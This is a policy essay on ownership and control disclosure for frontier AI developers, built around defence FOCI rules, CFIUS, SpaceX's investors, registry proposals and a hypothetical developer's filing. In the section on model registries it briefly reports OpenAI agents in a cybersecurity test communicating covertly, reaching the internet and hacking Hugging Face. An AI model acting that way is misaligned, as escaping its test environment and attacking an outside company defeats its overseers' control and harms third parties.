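The department estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 companies. It reached this rough figure by multiplying the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year by an assumed two bidders and five subcontractors. The figure is almost three times the 13,000 facilities that officials were struggling to monitor in 2019. PSC, a trade association for government contractors, supports risk-based checks but warns that the rule could delay contracts and keep out subcontractors. It wants clear timelines for DCSA's reviews.

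Under an exemption for commercial products and services, an AI developer that sells the Defense Department roughly the same model it sells to everyone else might not have to disclose anything. The exemption would end if a senior official decided that a contract put national security or sensitive data at risk, but the department has not yet chosen that official.

The proposal is also unclear about American owners. One passage requires contact details only for foreign beneficial owners, while another requires them for "each beneficial owner". Contractors would disclose this on Standard Form 328, which is almost entirely about foreign persons. The law uses the securities regulator's definition of a beneficial owner, which includes companies as well as people, so a contractor might be able to name a fund without naming anyone behind it.

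Congress may extend the rule before it takes effect. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved a provision to lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000. The committee's bill would also require the department to put one office in charge of handling risky investment from hostile countries, including investors who disguise their ownership. The bill left out Senators Warren and Grassley's proposal to change the definition of a beneficial owner.

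### When a foreign investor stops being passive

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review a foreign investment in a company whether or not that company is a government contractor. It can investigate deals that threaten national security, and the government can block or reverse them.

CFIUS has a broad test for control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* includes power that comes from a large minority stake, a special share, a contract or an informal agreement to act together. Since 2018 the committee has also been able to review some investments that do not give control, if the American business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. An investment of this kind qualifies if it gives the foreign investor any one of three rights:

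- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the company's board, a right to attend as an observer, or a right to nominate someone for either role
- involvement in the company's substantive decisions, other than by voting shares.

A limited partner in an investment fund can avoid review by having none of these rights. *Specific clarification for investment funds*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the example of a foreign limited partner that cannot control the fund and has no access to technical information, no board rights and no say in the decisions of the company the fund invests in. The committee has no jurisdiction over the partner's indirect stake. The partner may still serve on the fund's advisory committee, as long as the general partner remains in charge and other conditions hold.

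An investor's rights matter more than the amount invested. If the passive investor who supplied 70% of P's fund were foreign, CFIUS would probably have no jurisdiction over that investor's interest in developer D, because P makes the decisions. That would change if the investor could veto the fund's major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards. In an example in CustomsMobile's copy of the control rule, limited partners with those powers control the fund alongside the general partner.

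This test is sensible for a system meant to protect technology and decisions from foreign influence. But it depends on what investors receive in practice as well as what their contracts allow. A partner with no formal right to technical information might still get it from a friendly fund manager, and CFIUS would struggle to find out.

### SpaceX's Chinese investors

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, builds spy satellites for the American government. Chinese investors can legally own shares in a military contractor, so the important questions are how much they own, what they have learned and whether the government knows about them.

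Earlier court testimony described Chinese investors who had bought indirect stakes in SpaceX through funds and offshore companies. In testimony unsealed in 2025 at ProPublica's request, Iqbaljit Kahlon, the fund manager who raised money to buy SpaceX shares, said that some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", meaning the company's list of shareholders. The testimony did not identify them or give the size of their holdings.

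None of the known stakes is close to the 5% that would trigger the ownership question on Standard Form 328. The largest investment from an address in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia on Kahlon's list was $40 million, which would have been about 0.12% of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion. Investors from one country would together have needed nearly $1.7 billion to reach 5%. But the total Chinese stake is still unknown, and experts told ProPublica that federal officials often ask companies to add up all their Chinese investment.

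The investors' access to information could matter more to CFIUS than the size of their stakes. In 2021 Kahlon offered Leo Group, the Chinese company whose purchase SpaceX later cancelled, quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to SpaceX and a chance to interview its chief financial officer. The updates would probably not count as technical information, though a visit might reveal some. The lawyer for Kahlon's firm told ProPublica that its investors had received only fund accounts and quarterly valuations about SpaceX, and that the firm had given them no sensitive information.

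In 2020, a company belonging to a co-founder of MPCi, a Beijing venture capital firm, put $15 million into a SpaceX fund. MPCi backs some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors. The firm said that the co-founder was a Singapore citizen and had not received any non-public information. There is no evidence that the investor did anything improper.

SpaceX has said little in public. It opposed the release of the court records and did not answer ProPublica's questions. Its chief financial officer testified that Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean owners could make government contracts harder to win. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, it barred buyers in China and Hong Kong from the share offering, citing "regulatory and compliance risks".

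The evidence does not show that SpaceX broke the law or hid these investors from DCSA. Contractors' answers on Standard Form 328 are normally confidential, so SpaceX may have disclosed more to the government than to the public. Based on the known figures, SpaceX did not need to hide the investors to stay below the 5% threshold. Avoiding publicity is a more plausible motive, although Kahlon testified that executives also feared problems with national security regulators. In 2025, House Democrats asked the Defense Department about the investments, but it is unclear whether the department acted.

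### What would work for AI developers

Reviews of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cover several forms of control that ordinary ownership registers miss, including unused powers, loan terms and small holdings that should be counted together. The government also sees the agreements behind the ownership percentages. If the OpenAI Foundation were foreign, OpenAI would have to disclose the Foundation's power to appoint the whole board as well as its stake.

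The remedies also show that a government has options between approving an owner and banning it. An AI regulator could similarly require independent directors or a safety committee. Some developers already have such bodies, but the government's role in them is different. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, whereas DCSA must approve the trustees in a FOCI voting trust and can end the company's eligibility if the arrangement fails.

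FOCI review is of little use when the controlling owner is American. Elon Musk's majority of SpaceX's votes does not count as foreign control, however much power it gives him over xAI. The form's revenue question would not cover his business interests in China through Tesla, because Tesla is neither a parent nor a subsidiary of SpaceX. Officials could consider those interests under the broader questions, but only as a possible source of foreign influence, not to determine whether Musk answers to anyone for xAI's safety decisions.

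The government's leverage also depends on how much the developer wants its contracts. A developer with $2 billion in revenue and a $20 million classified contract could refuse every condition and lose only 1% of its sales. A developer with no such contracts would not face a FOCI review. An AI regulator would need powers that also covered private sales, such as fines or orders to withdraw a model.

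Copying the strictest FOCI remedies could make it harder to hold a parent company responsible. A proxy agreement protects a contractor by having proxy holders make its decisions instead of its owner. If an AI developer under such an agreement harmed someone, the parent would still have most of the money, but it could cite the agreement as evidence that it had not directed the developer's operations, which is the main question in a direct liability case.

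## What an AI regulator would need to be told

The Defense Department's ownership form covers votes, vetoes and loans, but only when a foreign person holds them. An AI regulator would need the same facts about domestic owners. It would also need to know things that ownership forms leave out, such as which company in a group holds the model weights, who can stop a training run, and whether each company could pay for the harm it might cause.

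### Proposals to register models

Most published proposals concern the model more than its owners. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national registry that Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Before deploying a very advanced model, a developer would have to tell the government the model's size, what data went into it, how it was tested and what risks the developer knew of. The model would not have to pass any test. Hadfield argues that governments know too little to write good safety rules because most of the knowledge is inside private companies, and that a confidential registry would begin to fix this.

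Buyers would do much of the enforcement. A business that bought access to a model without checking its registration would risk a penalty, as an employer does by hiring someone without checking their right to work. Foreign developers would therefore have to register to sell in the country. The government could also halt sales quickly by suspending a registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". The off-switch might require software that checks a model's status every time a customer uses it.

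*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer proposal that Hadfield co-wrote, lists eleven kinds of information for a registry. Only one, "basic information on the developing organization", is about the company behind the model. Hadfield notes that a registered company has an address for legal papers, so nobody needs to track down its shareholders before suing it. That makes owners less important for starting a lawsuit, but an address does not help a claimant whose defendant has no money, or a regulator whose order has to reach whoever holds the weights.

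Both proposals require registration before deployment, so they could miss models that a developer uses only internally. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that frontier developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The duty to file would have to begin with training to cover such a model. Training is also when a company becomes a frontier developer in California and New York.

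The closest American precedent for tracking a developer's assets is President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It called for reports on who owned and possessed the weights of the largest models, and on the existence and location of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What the filing would contain

| What the developer would report | Case that shows the need | Existing basis |
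|---|---|---|
| A chart of every entity between the developer and the people who control it, and of every affiliate that trains, holds or deploys its models | New York's list can end with the name of an SPV | Defence form; British and EU registers |
| Rights to appoint, remove or veto, including those in loans and supply contracts | Anthropic's trust elects most of the board but has no economic interest | Defence form; bank control tests |
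| Combined holdings of 5% or more | An investor can split one stake among several vehicles | Defence form; securities law |
| Which entity owns the weights and chips, runs the cluster, owns or leases the site, holds the permits and employs the staff | A sister company could buy the weights and perhaps fall outside American AI law | The 2023 order, for weights and clusters; the rest is new |
| Who can stop a training run or release, how fast, and who could resume it elsewhere | Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, a competitor | New |
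| Each entity's capital, insurance and guarantees | Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI's power plant subsidiary could pay a large judgment | Accounting rules, for some guarantees; the rest is new |
| Changes to any of these | DeepSeek took in two groups of investors within months | New York law; securities law |

The items marked as new are inferences from these cases and do not appear in either registry proposal.

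The entry on stopping power should give a post as well as a name, because people go on holiday and change jobs. It should also cover outsiders, such as a cloud company that can cut the power. A way to stop a system is of little use in an emergency if several companies each think another has to use it. Politicians have shown more interest in the technical means of stopping a system than in who has the authority to use them. Governor Hochul said in September that New York could require safeguards like an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported.

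Hadfield makes a point about AI agents that is similar to the entry on capital and insurance. If the law ever lets agents own property and be sued in their own names, Hadfield writes, they will need assets or insurance to meet claims against them. A thinly funded subsidiary can already leave claims unpaid for lack of either.

### Developer D's filing

D, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, is a private company with $2 billion in sales. It owns its weights and its chips, and borrowed money to buy the chips. A wholly owned Wyoming subsidiary owns the data centre site. Suppose also that this subsidiary holds the site's permits and has $5 million of capital and $50 million of insurance, with no guarantee from D, and that an outside contractor runs the machines.

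| Subject | D's answer | What New York's form would show |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Person P, through the general partner, the fund and the holding company | The holding company; P only if votes held through other entities count |
| Appointments | P can elect D's board | Nothing |
| Vetoes | Investor S can block a sale of D. The lender can block a sale of the weights, new debt or a change of chief executive | Nothing |
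| Combined holdings | S has 28.2% through six vehicles. A passive investor in the fund has an economic interest of 25.2% | S only if the state combines the six stakes; the passive investor only if indirect economic interests count |
| Assets and staff | D owns the weights and chips and employs the researchers. The Wyoming company owns the site and holds the permits. The contractor runs the machines | D's trading names, main address, New York offices and three contacts |
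| Power to stop | D's chief executive and head of research can order a stop within minutes. The contractor can cut the power | Nothing |
| Money | The Wyoming company has $55 million in capital and insurance, and no guarantee | Nothing |

On the narrowest reading of New York's law, D could name only the holding company in its list of current owners. An official would learn that the holding company owned 60% of D, but not who ran either company.

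The full filing is most useful when an official reads its entries together, because they can reveal a problem before an emergency. Here, P can elect a board that wants to stop a dangerous training run. But if the chief executive refuses to stop it, the board needs the lender's consent to appoint a replacement, and the lender's main concern is getting its money back. The board could give the order to someone else, or dismiss the chief executive anyway and risk a default.

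The entry on money also shows that if a fire at the site caused $200 million of harm, the Wyoming company could pay at most about $55 million. To recover the other $145 million, the victims would have to prove that D had run the site itself or persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil.

New York may not need a new statute to ask D for most of this, because its office can demand more information than the Act lists. But section 1428 requires large frontier developers to file, so the office might not be able to make the contractor, the lender or S confirm D's answers.

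### The lesson from spyware

A filing about one developer might still miss the companies around it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes this argument about spyware, which secretly gives its user access to another person's phone or computer. Its paper *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* maps 435 companies and people in 42 countries who took part in the spyware market between 1992 and 2023. Only 49 were vendors, and the others were subsidiaries, holding companies, suppliers, partners, investors and individuals.

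The Israeli vendor Candiru changed its name four times in nine years and ended up as Saito Tech. Its yearly name changes between 2016 and 2020 did not change its corporate structure. The parent company of Appin Security Group, an Indian vendor, had two other names before it became Sunkissed Organic Farms. Vendors also set up companies abroad. QuaDream, another Israeli vendor, formed one in Cyprus and later told a court that its only purpose was to promote QuaDream's products in the EU.

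About 14% of the vendors changed their names, compared with 34% of the holding companies. Some of the changes probably had ordinary causes, such as a takeover. The sample leaves out companies that the researchers could not find.

The Atlantic Council recommends that governments regulate the whole spyware network instead of pursuing firms one at a time. Vendors that sell to governments would have to disclose their suppliers and investors, and company registers would have to show former names. The think tank also wants an automatic review after any deal that affects ownership, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Vendors' Nebulous Ecosystem Helps Them Evade Sanctions*. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) proposes that brokers and resellers also be required to disclose their investors, subcontractors and parent companies, Tech Policy Press reported.

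The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not restrict AI sales to their subsidiaries. The article recommends that AI resellers and business customers disclose their ownership, and that officials track individuals who move from a restricted company to a new one.

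Disclosure alone would not have prevented the Singapore sales, which went ahead because they were legal. OpenAI says that it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections, so it already knew it had such customers. Hidden identity mattered more in another of the article's examples, in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. Identity checks on customers might have caught those accounts, but a list of Anthropic's owners would not have.

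A frontier developer also cannot disappear as easily as a spyware firm, because it has data centres, power contracts and a well-known brand. The smaller companies around it, including the SPVs that hold its shares and the resellers that offer its models, are more like spyware firms in this respect. The filing should therefore give every entity's former names and its legal entity identifier, which stays the same when a name changes. It should also list any outside company with its own copy of the weights, because that company could keep running a model after the developer had withdrawn it.

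### Percentages or control

The choice of test decides which names D has to report.

| Test | Whom D would report |
|---|---|
| 5% of the votes, for each direct shareholder separately | The holding company |
| 25% of the economic interest, traced and combined | S and the passive investor |
| 5% of the votes, traced and combined | P and S |
| Power to direct D's decisions | P |

No single test finds everyone a regulator might want to know about, so the most sensible approach is to use both a control test with no minimum stake and a 5% threshold for combined votes or economic interests. D would then report P, S and the passive investor, and label each according to what they could do. Without these labels, an official might assume that the passive investor's 25.2% counted for more than P's 0.36%.

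D is in a much better position to apply a control test than a chip exporter judging a foreign customer, because D has its own charter, loan agreement and shareholder contracts. To address the usual objection that control tests are vague, a regulator could also publish examples of what counts as control, as the Federal Reserve does for banks. Investors would then design deals to stay just outside the examples, so the regulator should keep the right to ask about any arrangement.

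D cannot see who is behind S's six vehicles, but it can ask. Every shareholder that is a company, partnership or trust could have a duty to tell D who directs its votes, however small its stake. D has seven such shareholders, the holding company and the six vehicles. If the six vehicles answered honestly, they would all name S. Dividing the stake among more vehicles would not hide S, because each new vehicle would have the same duty.

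It also limits the loss of privacy. An SPV with 80 passive investors would have to name the manager who votes its shares and any investor whose combined interest in D reached 5%, but not the rest. The regulator would not learn where all the money came from. Sanctions officials might need to know that, but it rarely affects who can decide to release a model.

Cost is a weak objection for a company like D. If lawyers charged $1 million a year to prepare the filing, D would spend 0.05% of its sales on it. The expense would be harder on a start-up with no revenue, though its ownership chart would usually be shorter. McKernon and colleagues want a registry to collect only necessary information and to rely on what developers already have. Most of this filing meets that standard, since a developer should already know such things as who can shut down its own cluster.

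### Checking the answers

Britain's company register has listed infants as owners, which shows what happens when nobody checks the entries. An AI regulator would have an easier job than Companies House, because few companies train frontier models. Even 50 filings would be far fewer than the thousands of facilities that American defence officials monitor. But New York's office is still new, and reading a loan agreement or a partnership contract takes skill.

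McKernon and colleagues want governments to run a registry directly, with little outsourcing. For AI safety rules more generally, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed licensing private firms that would compete to regulate developers under government supervision. Such firms might have the technical staff that a state office lacks. But they would depend on developers for their fees, which would make it harder for them to accuse a client of hiding its owner. A government could use these firms to test technical claims and leave questions about ownership to its own staff.

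An AI regulator could borrow a cheap method from auditors, who check a company's bank balance by writing to the bank. The regulator could write to D's lender, contractor and corporate shareholders and ask what rights each has over D. If D had left out the lender's veto, the lender's reply would reveal it. The method fails when both sides lie, as BCCI and its nominees did, so the regulator would also need the power to see bank records and side agreements.

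Other industries go further. McKernon and colleagues describe the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers American laboratories that handle dangerous germs and toxins. Each laboratory must report which substances it will handle, who has access to them and how it keeps them secure. Inspectors confirm the answers, and officials run background checks on key people. A comparable check for D would be a drill in which an inspector asks the people on the list to halt a small test job and times them.

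### Who may read the filing

Hadfield and McKernon and colleagues would keep registry entries confidential, while the Atlantic Council wants company registers open to everyone. They disagree partly because the registry entries would include details of a model's design, which are trade secrets, while company registers would name a company's owners, which investors, journalists and researchers can use to check the company's claims.

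The filing could have two parts. The public part would name the people who control the developer, explain how they control it, and list each company in the group and what it does. The confidential part would list investors without control, loan terms, insurance limits, the locations of computing clusters, and the people who can stop a training run. Insurance limits belong in the confidential part because a claimant who knows the limit may simply demand that amount.

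People who control a developer might object to the public part on privacy grounds, as the owners did in the Sovim case. A law limited to frontier developers would affect far fewer people than the register in that case did. Someone at real risk of violence could apply to have personal details withheld, as they can in Britain.

The risk of espionage is harder to dismiss. A foreign intelligence service would want a single file that listed every large cluster and the people with authority over it. Governments have had sensitive records stolen before. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its Office of Personnel Management.

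The best way for a regulator to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it. It needs to know that D's head of research can stop a run and how to reach that person at night, but it does not need passwords, network diagrams or the exact location of D's weights. It could keep personal names and cluster locations on a system with no internet connection. New York should also write a clear exemption from its freedom of information law before it asks for anything this sensitive.

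### When to update it

Section 1428 sets no number of days for reporting a material change or a transfer of the model. McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or correct their registry entries twice a year. That is a reasonable minimum, but several events should trigger an earlier update:

- a change in who controls the developer or can appoint most of its board
- a transfer of the weights, or a copy that goes to an outside company
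- a new operator for the cluster, or a new holder of its permits
- a change in who can stop a run
- a default that lets a lender take over assets
- the end of an important guarantee or insurance policy.

Five business days would be enough time to report most of these, as it is for an investor whose stake passes 5% of a listed company. A planned transfer of control or of the weights may be impossible to reverse, so it should require thirty days' notice to give the regulator time to ask who the buyer is. Routine share sales by employees should not require a report.

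D might already report some of the same facts elsewhere. If it had classified contracts, it would have to send the Defense Department its shareholder agreements, and if it went public, it would have to disclose its main owners to the SEC. A regulator could accept copies of those documents and ask only for what they left out. Narayan suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports securely, and ownership filings could be shared the same way. New York's legislature could also let its office accept equivalent federal filings on ownership, as the office already may for incident reports. One company in D's group could file for the whole group.

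### Penalties that a large developer would notice

A full year of New York's daily penalties would equal D's sales over a little more than an hour and a half. The attorney general can seek larger sums, but according to EconoTimes, the offence of making false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's safety framework. It therefore might not cover a false list of owners.

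McKernon and colleagues propose fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. The EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for companies that provide general-purpose models. For D, 3% would be $60 million. A fine based on turnover would do little to a start-up that spends billions and sells nothing, so the law could use annual spending on AI research instead whenever that is higher.

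Even a large fine may not deter D from hiding who S is. Suppose D would lose a contract worth $200 million in profit if officials learned S's name, and had a 50% chance of getting away with hiding it. The expected fine would be $30 million, so D could still expect to gain by lying. Criminal liability for the executive who signed the filing would make lying less attractive, because D could not easily pay someone to go to prison.

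If S deceived D, fining D also makes no sense, and the penalty should fall on S. British law already lets a company freeze the shares of an investor who ignores its questions about who controls them, which stops the investor from voting, selling or collecting dividends. But freezing S's 28.2% would raise the holding company's share of the remaining votes from 60% to almost 84%. If D's charter counted only those votes, P could approve a sale of D that S had been able to block. So a regulator would have to consider who gained from the penalty as well as who suffered it.

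Suspending a model's registration would hurt a developer more than any fine, but it would also hurt innocent customers. Suspension is appropriate when a developer has deliberately concealed who controls it, but not when it has only filed a form late.

Strict rules might also persuade D to move abroad. Hadfield would make registration a condition of selling in the country, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its head office. This is convincing for a large market but less so for a small one, which a developer could give up. It also does little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. D has a data centre and 1,000 employees, so it could not leave as easily as a spyware vendor with a small office. But it could train its next model in another country and use it only there.

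### Powers to inspect and to act

A complete and honest filing can still give a misleading idea of who has influence. No chart of OpenAI's structure in 2023 would have shown that its staff could force the board to take Sam Altman back. To learn about that kind of influence, a regulator needs legal powers to interview people and read their messages.

Inspection matters even more when someone is lying. The regulator must be able to demand records from shareholders, lenders and contractors as well as from D, and to enter a data centre to see whose programs are running. It would need help from foreign authorities if the records were in the Cayman Islands.

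The regulator must also be able to act on what it finds. Knowing that D's Wyoming subsidiary has only $55 million behind it doesn't protect the neighbours unless the regulator can require more insurance or a guarantee from D. If a model were dangerous, the regulator could order D's chief executive to stop the work. If he or she refused, the regulator would need to order the contractor to cut the power, and then to reach every other company that had a copy of the weights.
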